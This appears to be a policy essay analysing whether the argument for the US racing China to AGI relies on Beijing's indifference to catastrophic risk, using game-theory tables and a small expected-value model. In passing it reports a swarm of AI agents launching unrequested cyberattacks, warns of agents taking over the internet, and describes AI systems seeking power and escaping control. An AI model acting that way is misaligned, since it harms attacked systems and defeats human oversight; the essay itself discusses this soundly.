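# How far the case for racing China on AI depends on Beijing being indifferent to the risk

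## The case for racing and four meanings of "indifferent"

The case for racing China on AI is the argument that the United States must build the most advanced AI systems before China does, because whoever builds them first will hold lasting power over everyone else. American officials, AI executives and analysts have made versions of this argument, and since 2024 it has shaped advice to Congress and the White House's AI policy. Many of its advocates accept that AI could do enormous harm, but they want the United States to keep building quickly because they think slowing down would let China take the lead.

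One version of that last step is that Chinese leaders are indifferent to the danger. If they are, American caution achieves little, because Chinese companies will build the same risky systems, perhaps a little later and with less care. But "indifferent" can mean several things, and the people who made the case for racing relied on some of those meanings much more than others.

### The main terms

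Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that. Writers on racing define AGI differently. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, defined it in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition is close to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least matches the most competent humans in every domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods.

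The racing argument depends less on the exact threshold than on what the system would let its owner do. The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires a lead large enough for "complete world domination". In this argument, AGI could do most of the work that people now do, including research, and large groups of such systems working together could speed up economic and technological progress enormously. The country that controlled them would then turn its economic and technical superiority into military superiority.

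Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control over events. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the threshold for catastrophe at 100 million deaths or harm of comparable moral weight. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. The worry is that developers might build a system whose goals differ from human ones, and that it would seek power and resources because those help with almost any goal.

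Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list other routes to catastrophe: a group using perfectly obedient AGI to dominate everyone else, a war that one country starts to keep another from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a slow handover of power to AI systems without anyone deciding on it. A government could fear loss of control but not fear obedient AGI in the hands of a dominant state, if it expected to be that state. So in judging whether Beijing is indifferent to the risk, the dangers that matter most are those that would also harm China.

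Racing means setting the pace of AI development mainly to stay ahead of a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say it gives a country two priorities. The country avoids rules or voluntary limits that might slow its own frontier AI development, and it tries to slow its competitors. Export controls on chips serve the second priority, and opponents of domestic safety regulation often appeal to the first.

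Pacing, the main alternative to racing short of a full stop, means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, adopted the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he asked companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and asked that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. A country can race and still do a good deal of safety work. The two policies diverge when that work needs more time than the rival's progress seems to allow.

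### How the case grew

American fear of losing an AI race to China is older than the argument about AGI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI news site Transformer, traces it to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, more specific ideas spread in Washington: AGI might come soon and suddenly, and the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. The article is openly critical of the racing story, and its author co-wrote a paper against racing, but it is a useful record of who said what and when.

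Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the best-known version of those ideas. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI smarter than people. According to Lawfare, he released a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024. It forecast AGI as early as 2027. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the United States must win because superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, which a dictatorship could use to conquer others and make its rule permanent.

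Aschenbrenner's main illustration was the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition had technology perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of it. The ground war lasted 100 hours; 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that the leader could even find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were used. The war shows what a lead of decades can do. A lead of a year or two could match it only if AI systems compressed decades of military research into a few years, and Aschenbrenner granted that unknown limits and frictions could slow that down. He also argued that a lead of about two years, unlike one of two months, would improve safety by letting the United States slow down at critical moments.

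Amodei published a version of the case the same year, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente strategy", which Transformer traces to a draft from the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until its adversaries were better off giving up the competition. He argued that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate", so democracies should set the terms on which the technology enters the world.

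The argument reached Congress as formal advice in November 2024, when all 12 members of the USCC voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its ten key recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense would give the AI industry's supplies a top priority rating. The commissioners attached no reason to the recommendation, but they gave one in the report's chapter on *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which argues that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power its way and profit far into the century. The following February, two of the commissioners discussed the proposal with Axios, whose *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) noted a "broad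 bipartisan appetite to outcompete China" and little interest in regulating AI.

The Trump administration kept the goal of winning the race but changed what counted as winning. At the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), titled "Winning the Race", Trump called it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The reason given on the administration's *AI Action Plan* website is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarized the policy as treating AI dominance as foundational to national security. AGI mattered less to the people behind the policy. Transformer quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissing imminent AGI as "a distraction", and David Sacks, then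 the administration's AI czar, defining victory as a world that runs on American technology.

A race for market share differs from a race for a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count competing for market share as racing to AGI, because a race needs a defined end, and a country that falls behind in ordinary economic competition can catch up later. Even if the administration's reasons are persuasive, they do not justify accepting extra catastrophic risk to gain a few months, since on this view the loser suffers nothing irreversible.

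Anthropic returned to the older form of the argument in May 2026 with the paper *2028*, which describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and in the other the two countries are nearly level. Anthropic wanted democracies to have the larger lead because, it argued, the Chinese Communist Party would use frontier AI for automated repression and military advantage, and a neck-and-neck race would press companies on both sides to skip safety measures. The company was wary of the word "race" because, it said, the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it expected a continuing contest. But Anthropic also wrote in the paper of a chance to "lock in" a lead, which is hard to reconcile with that caution.

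Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in a post that Transformer quotes that the "real threat to AI safety" would come from some other country writing the world's rules for the technology in America's place. Most advocates had presented safety as something to weigh against speed, but Bessent presented American leadership as the way to keep AI safe.

By September 2026 Amodei had moved some way from scaling quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI was advancing much faster because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including on the AI company Hugging Face. He now wanted companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he still held that not building the technology would place it in authoritarian hands.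 He thought a coordinated slowdown could provide more time without the United States losing its lead. Whether it could depends partly on what China would do in the meantime, and so on whether Beijing is indifferent to the risk.

### Four things "indifferent" can mean

Someone who calls Beijing indifferent may mean that its leaders do not believe in the risk. They could disbelieve it for two reasons. They might think that AGI is far away or not a useful idea, in which case they have no reason to fear it or to sprint for it. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI blueprint, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Alternatively, they might expect AGI soon and be confident that people will keep control of it. Only the second view produces the rival that racing advocates should fear most, one that sprints for AGI with no worry about the risk to slow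 it down.

Indifference can also mean that the leaders accept that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe but give that risk little weight beside economic growth, military strength or the Party's hold on power. This differs from disbelief in how they would respond to new evidence. A frightening accident might change the mind of a leader who had thought AI safe, but it would do much less to sway one who already believed the danger was real and had decided to live with it.

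A third possibility is that the risk would not lead Beijing to slow down, whatever Beijing thinks of it. It might refuse because it doubts the risk is real or gives it little weight. But a government terrified of losing control of AI might also refuse if it expected its rival to press on and then dominate it. Calling the refusal "indifference" is misleading, since the government may care a great deal and see no safe way to act on its concern. A believable American commitment to slow down too might change a fearful government's behavior, but it would not move one that did not care.

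Finally, people sometimes mean that Chinese developers test too little, release models with weak safeguards, or publish models that anyone can download and strip of protections. This carelessness by companies and engineers might reflect the leadership's views, but it might equally come from a shortage of money, computing power or experienced staff, or from rules that officials have not yet written.

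Evidence for one of these claims often looks like evidence for another. Anthropic reported in *2028* that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. That is some evidence of careless practice, although labs may also run tests they don't publish. It is no evidence about what the Politburo believes. Inferring disbelief from careless practice would fail in America too. Amodei wrote in September that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic, but in the same essay he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Similarly, a worried speech by a Chinese leader would be evidence that he believes in the risk, but it would not show whether he would give up even a month of progress to reduce it.

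### What advocates of racing wrote about Beijing

Racing advocates most often rely on the claim that China would not slow down. Aschenbrenner made this claim openly when he dismissed an international safety treaty as "fanciful". He argued that if both governments took AGI seriously enough to worry about its safety, they would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently, so both would have reason to break any agreement.

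The same reasoning applies to the United States, which Aschenbrenner also expected to race "no holds barred" if the lead were only two months. By his own account, Washington would be "indifferent" in the same sense as Beijing, and for the same reason. His claim is also a prediction about how governments would act under a pressure that neither had yet faced when he wrote. He supported it mostly by analogy with past arms control agreements, which became unstable when weapons numbers were very low or technology was changing fast.

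Sacks made a looser version of the claim in January 2025, when he welcomed Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. These arguments require only that China carry on while America holds back. They do not depend on why China would carry on, and the people making them did not say. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the case for racing also includes the assumption that some other actor is racing or likely to race, but no assumption about what that actor thinks of catastrophe.

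Among these authors, only Anthropic clearly claimed that Chinese labs are careless in practice. It wrote that their safety practice is not on a par with that of American labs, but granted in the same sentence that growing numbers of researchers in China's labs and policy community are concerned about AI safety. It thus partly denied that the Chinese disbelieve in the risk, at least below the leadership. Anthropic stressed the leaders' ambition, describing the Party as "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power. It also thought talks with Beijing on safety would go best when America held a large lead, which makes sense only if Chinese policy can respond to circumstances. Aschenbrenner raised carelessness once, as a hypothetical, writing that China could move through the last stages faster if it were willing to apply less caution than the United States.

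Hardly anyone claimed that Chinese leaders don't believe in the risk or care little about it. Aschenbrenner thought the Party had yet to "wake up" to AGI, but he treated this as temporary and built his case on what would happen afterwards. He said he did not know the Party's intentions and that it might come to see AI as a threat to itself and regulate it heavily, though he would not count on that. Amodei did not mention how Beijing views the danger in the passage that sets out his entente strategy. He feared what an authoritarian government would do with AI that works, and his plan ends with adversaries accepting a bargain because it serves their interests.

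The remaining statements only hint at indifference. When Bessent wrote that the threat to safety lies in other nations setting the standard, he implied that those nations would set a worse one, but he did not say whether that was because their leaders do not care, their companies cut corners, or their standards would serve other interests. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, was more definite about motive. In an essay that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he wrote that China sees AI as a tool of "authoritarian population control, full stop". But that describes what Beijing wants AI for, and a government that wants AI to control its population has an obvious interest in being able to control the AI.

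In its 2024 report, the USCC described a leader whom nobody could any longer dissuade from steps that might start a catastrophic war, and a government with a "blatant disregard" for international agreements. This is weak evidence that Xi Jinping would also gamble with human extinction over AI, which the commissioners did not claim but a reader could easily infer. A leader may risk a war because he expects to win it, and there is nothing for him to win if AI systems escape control.

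## The premises and how they combine

Hardly any advocate of racing claimed that Chinese leaders disbelieve in catastrophic AI risk, so the case for racing must get most of its force from other premises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions that typically motivate it:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Controlling AGI while competitors do not gives a country a decisive strategic advantage.
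- A nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing to AGI, or probably will.

To see which premises depend on Beijing's indifference, suppose that Chinese leaders were as worried about losing control of AI as American leaders are. If a premise would still be true, it does not depend on Beijing's indifference.

Beijing would not need to worry much about AI to match Washington's concern. *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. The worry also has to be about AI that nobody controls. The same article reports a warning by Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten political security and critical infrastructure.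 Someone who never thinks about loss of control can still fear that hostile forces will use AI that obeys them.

### The four assumptions

The claim that AGI is feasible soon is about the technology, so its truth does not depend on how much Chinese leaders worry about the risk. It makes the race urgent, since few people would care so much about being first if AGI were many decades away.

The claim about decisive advantage does not depend on Beijing's attitude to risk either, but there are other objections to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single improvement in AI would let its owner dominate everyone else. In their example, a country whose AI is at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but might not dominate one only slightly behind. A lead that large would be hard to get, because a rival could steal the leader's models or attack its data centers. They also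 cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance.

Bauschard (2026) raises the related objection in *The Race to What?* that a country can lead in one kind of AI and trail in another, and that AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, energy, engineers and military units. This is a good reason not to infer domination from a higher benchmark score. The objection is weaker against the version of the argument in which AGI does most of the research and engineering itself, although the factories would still need to be built.

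None of this depends on whether Beijing fears catastrophe. Chinese leaders terrified of losing control of AI might still steal an American model, and they would have an extra reason to sabotage one they thought was dangerous.

The assumption that it matters who holds the advantage also doesn't depend on how Beijing views the risk of losing control. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent made this assumption before a congressional committee, saying it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this".

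If anything, a careful authoritarian government is more worrying on this point than a careless one, because it is more likely to end up with powerful AI that obeys it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly write in a footnote that learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic might raise the probability of catastrophic misuse.

They also separate a national version of this assumption, in which a government thinks a rival's dominance would be bad for its own country, from a moral version, in which it thinks that dominance would be worse for the world. They chose to argue against the national version because it assumes less. The moral version requires showing that the United States would use overwhelming power much better than China would, but a government acting only for its own citizens can skip that comparison.

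A rival could be racing whether it is indifferent to the risk or worried about it, since a worried government might race because it feared being dominated. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that China was racing to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, talent still moved between leading labs and countries, and companies published many frontier models openly. In May 2026, however, Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models proprietary. Companies may do that for commercial reasons, so it is only slight evidence of a race.

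Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe three arguments that support racing, in order to address the strongest form of the view. Safe AGI would bring enormous benefits, so it is better to have it earlier. Research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their designers and users intend, may need more capable systems to study and to use as researchers. And AI may start to speed up its own development, so that AGI and a decisive advantage would follow quickly. These reasons for building quickly would apply even if China had no AI industry.

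### What the payoff tables assume about the rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the assumptions as a game between two countries, each of which either races or holds back. They score each outcome but warn readers to put little weight on the scores beyond their order. They start with scores that fit the racing view and revise them step by step.

| Outcome, from one country's point of view | The racing view | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting decisive advantage | After adding cooperation |
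|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racing view, the US and China face a prisoner's dilemma. If the other country holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other country races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

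Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that a race would be more dangerous than its advocates admit, because it leaves less time for safety research, new laws and diplomacy. They lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. This makes a mutual race a worse outcome, but it gives neither country a reason to stop racing, because racing against a racer still scores higher than holding back. So a government could accept everything they say about catastrophic risk and still conclude that it should race.

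Their doubts about decisive advantage matter more to the choice. They cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, which equals the score for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is correct, but racing now ties with holding back if the rival holds back, and it still scores higher if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still lean toward racing.

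The advice finally changes when cooperation is added to the game. The score for mutual restraint rises to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would limit the risks of AI and cooperation might also make war less likely. The game is now a stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each can catch a hare alone. Each country does best by matching the other's choice to race or hold back, so the outcome depends on what each believes the other will do.

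The two countries have identical scores in every version of the game, so the rival is exactly as worried about catastrophe as the United States. It still races in the first two versions, which is the clearest sign that the basic argument for racing does not depend on Beijing being indifferent to the risk.

Suppose China's scores stay as they are on the racing view, so that it sees little extra danger in a race, while America's scores change as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. In the prisoner's dilemma nothing changes, because China would have raced anyway. In the stag hunt, a worried China would hold back if it trusted the United States to do the same, but an indifferent China would race regardless, and America's best reply would be to race too. Beijing's indifference therefore matters most to people who think mutual restraint would be best, because they can't get that outcome if they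 are wrong about Chinese leaders.

The table always scores being dominated 0, below a mutual race, which assumes that being dominated is the worse outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a footnote that human extinction and the other risks of a race may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage. If so, a mutual race would be the worst outcome, and a country facing a rival certain to race might do better to hold back. They take no position on that case, because they think no rival is certain to race whatever others do.

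### What the entente version adds

The four assumptions would justify racing by any strong country, China as readily as the United States, and they give no reason to think that an American lead would make the world safer. The entente version, which Amodei and Anthropic have developed, adds three premises to supply that reason.

The first added premise is that Chinese systems would be less safe than American ones. Anthropic pointed to Chinese labs' thin record of published safety tests, how often their models complied with dangerous requests, and their habit of releasing models openly. Of all the premises, this one weakens most if Beijing is as worried as Washington, because Beijing would then have a motive to demand more testing and could order its companies to do it. Chinese labs might still be less careful because they have fewer chips or weaker rules, but there would be less reason to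 expect the difference to last.

The entente version also assumes that a lead buys time for safety, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both argued. Anthropic added that governments in a close race could become reluctant to regulate. Amodei acknowledged in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, that taking time to build AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian nations. If Beijing were worried about the risk, a lead would still buy time, since Chinese labs would still be some months behind, but the United States would need it less because Beijing might slow down too.

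The last added premise is that democracies can bring Beijing into an agreement later, from a position of strength. In May 2026, Bessent treated this as already happening, saying that America's lead was the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A simpler explanation is that Chinese leaders see risks of their own in powerful AI, and Beijing's interest in talks fits either explanation.

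The premise that Chinese leaders can be brought in is easier to believe if they worry about catastrophe. It is much harder to believe if they care little about it and would go on caring little, because then only pressure or payment could bring them in. The entente version is therefore more convincing if Chinese labs are careless now and Chinese leaders can be persuaded later. Both can be true, since one claim is about companies and the other about leaders.

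### The two grounds in Amodei's 2026 essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei put much of this into one sentence. He had just agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. As Bauschard quotes the passage, Amodei's reasons were that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" and that, "even if they avoid those risks", the projects would be in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

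Only the part about alignment concerns anyone's attitude to risk, and even there Amodei predicted what Chinese projects will do without mentioning what they believe. The prediction could come true under any of the four meanings of indifference. It also compares Chinese projects with US companies, so it depends on American conduct as much as Chinese. The phrase about US companies "carefully preventing" these risks is hard to reconcile with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that Amodei described in the same essay.

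Amodei began the part about military domination with "even if", setting aside the alignment danger completely, and claimed that a Chinese lead would still be grave. This argument would be unaffected if Beijing were as worried as Washington, or much more worried. Anyone who accepts it can reach his conclusion about a Chinese lead without relying on anything he wrote about Chinese carelessness.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming that Chinese AI will obey the state that built it. That is an unfair reading of this sentence, which covers both Chinese AI that escapes control and Chinese AI that does not. The objection has more force against the American side of the argument. Amodei's sentence does not compare a Chinese lead with an American lead that goes wrong, and the danger of a Chinese lead is a reason to race only if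 racing makes an American lead safe enough to be worth having.

By Bauschard's account, Amodei also held in the essay that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects could otherwise pull ahead. This limit depends on Chinese projects continuing at roughly their present speed, whether out of recklessness, ambition or fear.

### A small model of the choice

Some arithmetic can show how the two grounds combine. Suppose that the United States either races or paces, and that afterwards either the United States or China leads in advanced AI. Four quantities describe what happens:

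- L is the chance that the United States ends up leading.
- a is the chance of catastrophe if the United States leads.
- c is the chance of catastrophe if China leads.
- v is the worth of a world that China leads without a catastrophe, on a scale where an American-led world is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0.

The expected value of a policy is then

value = L(1 − a) + (1 − L)(1 − c)v

The first term covers the worlds where the United States leads and avoids catastrophe. The second covers the worlds where China leads and avoids catastrophe, each of which counts for only v.

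A Chinese-led world is worth (1 − c)v on average, which is c + (1 − c)(1 − v) less than a safe American-led world. The first term, c, is Amodei's alignment ground. The second, (1 − c)(1 − v), is his domination ground, which counts only when Chinese projects avoid catastrophe, consistent with the "even if" in his sentence.

The following figures are invented, chosen to show how the argument behaves and not to estimate anything. Suppose that racing gives the United States a 90 percent chance of leading, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, so L = 0.9 and a = 0.10. Suppose that pacing halves the danger but costs a good deal of the lead, so L = 0.6 and a = 0.05. Then

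racing = 0.81 + 0.1(1 − c)v

pacing = 0.57 + 0.4(1 − c)v

Racing is better whenever (1 − c)v is less than 0.8, that is, when a Chinese-led world, after allowing for the chance that Chinese AI ends in catastrophe, is worth less than 80% of a safe American-led one.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.10 | c = 0.20 | c = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.4, racing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| v = 0.4, pacing | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
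| v = 1, racing | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| v = 1, pacing | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

With v at 0.4, racing is the better choice at every value of c, even at zero, where Chinese developers are perfectly safe. A higher c increases racing's advantage, but no evidence about Beijing's attitude to catastrophe could eliminate it.

If v is 1, the person choosing does not mind which country leads as long as nobody causes a catastrophe. Racing is then the better choice only if c is above 0.20, which is twice the danger of American racing and four times the danger of American pacing. The case for racing therefore depends on Chinese AI development being much more dangerous than American development, and the usual reason for expecting that is some kind of Chinese indifference to the risk.

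If Beijing were as careful as a racing United States, c would be 0.10, and pacing would score 0.93 to racing's 0.90. These figures are invented, but pacing scores higher with any figures as long as v is 1, Chinese development is no more dangerous than American racing, and pacing makes American systems safer while leaving the United States some chance of leading. This is because the lead that pacing gives up goes to a country no more likely than a racing United States to cause a catastrophe.

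Between those extremes, Chinese carelessness matters only if v is above 0.8. At 0.9, racing is the better choice if c is above roughly 0.11. So the argument for racing needs Beijing to be indifferent only if its advocates drop, or nearly drop, their worry about who rules. Advocates who keep that worry don't need the premise, at least while American racing is this safe. If a were much higher, the case for racing would fail too.

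Someone who sets v = 0.4 would rather gamble on an American-led world with a 59 percent chance of catastrophe than accept a Chinese-led world for certain. That may be reasonable if humanity would recover from the catastrophe and Chinese rule would be permanent and brutal. It is much harder to defend if the catastrophe is human extinction. People who think extinction would be far worse than domination must set v close to 1, and they are the ones whose support for racing depends on what Beijing is like.

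### What the model leaves out

The most questionable invented figure is the drop in L from 0.9 to 0.6. It assumes that Chinese labs would keep advancing while American labs slowed, but Chinese labs owe part of their progress to American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and buy training material more cheaply a few months later. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or methods would shrink the American lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that pacing American labs is valuable partly because it would slow China too. ChinaTalk's figure rests partly on scarce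 evidence about how much Chinese labs gain from American outputs, so it is a reason to doubt the steep drop but does not show how large the drop should be.

The effect on the result could be large. If pacing lowered L only to 0.85, with v at 0.4, c at zero and everything else unchanged, pacing would be worth about 0.87 and racing 0.85. Racing would be the better choice only if a Chinese-led world had a chance of catastrophe above 87 percent, so even someone who badly wants America to lead would have good reason to pace.

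The model also assumes that only the leader can cause a catastrophe. If Chinese labs, a year behind, instead build the same dangerous systems a year later, the chance c applies to the American-led worlds as well as the Chinese-led ones. It then lowers the value of racing and pacing in the same proportion and drops out of the comparison, so someone with v at 1 should pace however reckless Beijing is. Amodei's alignment ground therefore supports racing only if an American lead would reduce the danger from Chinese systems, by keeping China from building them, persuading it to build them more safely or defending against them when they fail.

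Racing and pacing are also not the only options. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can inspect them and whether they will hold them back, rather than being fixed. If so, a company could lower a without giving up much speed. An America with L at 0.9 and a at 0.05 would do better than the careless racer in the table, whatever c and v were.

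L depends on more than speed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi summarizes Amodei as answering worries about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Export controls on chips are the obvious example of such a restraint. A government can keep its lead by limiting a rival's chips while its own companies slow down, and Amodei now recommends this combination.

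The risk c is fixed in the model, but in reality it might depend on what America does. Chinese labs might cut more corners if they felt they had to catch up, or fewer if the United States slowed down and Beijing decided to do the same.

The model also assigns the same value to every American-led world without a catastrophe. In the passage Tangermann quotes, Amodei warned that the AI tools needed to fight autocracies could be "turned inward to create tyranny in our own countries". The more likely that is, the smaller the advantage of an American-led world, and the closer v should be to 1.

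Finally, the two countries might fight before either leads. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. If such a war counts as a catastrophe, then at v = 0.4 and c = 0, racing would have to add about a 14 percent chance of war before pacing became the better choice. At v = 1 and c = 0.30, where racing leads by only 0.88 to 0.85, about 3 percent would be enough.

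## Fear of authoritarian control of advanced AI

The fear that China would use obedient AI to dominate others does not depend on how Chinese leaders view catastrophic risk. Advocates who rely on this fear still need to show that obedient AI would make authoritarian power much greater or more lasting, and that racing is a good way to prevent that.

### From human enforcers to lasting rule

A dictator depends on police, censors and soldiers, and some of them will refuse the worst orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that also warned of tyranny at home, Amodei argued that this dependence limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, and that AI could remove the limit. Armed drones could follow individual citizens, and a single system could read a country's communications, list everyone who disagrees with the government and find disloyal groups before they grow.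 AI agents that had known people for years could also shape their opinions.

The same technology could make a government stronger abroad. Amodei imagined swarms of millions or billions of armed drones, each run by powerful AI and coordinated by an even more powerful system. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that once robots can do physical work, factories could multiply rapidly and economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. In his scenario, the leading country's economy would dwarf the others within a decade at most, and that country could win by sheer quantity of weapons.

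Amodei gave two reasons why such power might last. People without powerful AI of their own would find it very hard to overthrow a government that has it. And because each generation of AI can help design the next, the leading country might keep pulling further ahead.

Only the second of these depends on having a lead. Amodei acknowledged that several countries could have equally powerful AI, with none able to conquer the others, and each could still repress its own people. An American lead would free people in China only if the United States used it to restrain Beijing. Amodei did hope that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. That is a much more ambitious goal than defending democracies from attack.

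### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic made a similar argument in its May 2026 paper and pointed to what the Party already does. In Xinjiang, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance. Anthropic added that China's exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. *We could win the AI war*, a Fox News opinion piece that supports competing hard with China, cites a Human Rights Watch finding that a predictive system in Xinjiang flagged Uyghur Muslims for detention though they had committed no crime.

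This is strong evidence that the Party is willing to use AI for repression, but weaker evidence that AI can replace human enforcers. The system in Xinjiang was used to select people for detention, but officers still had to detain and guard them. It made the enforcers more effective, whereas Amodei fears a state that hardly needs them.

Anthropic supports its military argument by citing the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) purchases of commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that the PLA uses to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The trade site DroneXL (2026) reported that in January the PLA demonstrated one operator directing 200 fixed-wing drones. But Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The PLA evidently benefits from models that are not the best in the world, and an American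 lead would not stop it from using them.

Anthropic's best example of why it matters who is first was its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who was skeptical of quick military dominance in his work with Dafoe, replied to the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He found the example partly valid, because Chinese rules might require labs to report vulnerabilities to the government. But he thought the rules were unclear about who must report, and he was not convinced that AI would help attackers more than defenders.

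### If Beijing fears losing control

If Beijing feared losing control of AI, it would be more careful, and so more likely to end up with AI that obeys it. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese lead would end in an AI catastrophe 50 percent of the time if Beijing were careless and 10 percent of the time if it were careful, and that otherwise the Party would end up securely in charge of obedient AI. The chance of secure Party control would then be 90 percent with a careful Beijing and 50 percent with a careless one, so the fear of authoritarian control would be more justified if Beijing were careful. A Chinese lead would still be less bad overall with a careful Beijing, because tyranny would replace some of the catastrophes, unless lasting tyranny is worse than an AI catastrophe.

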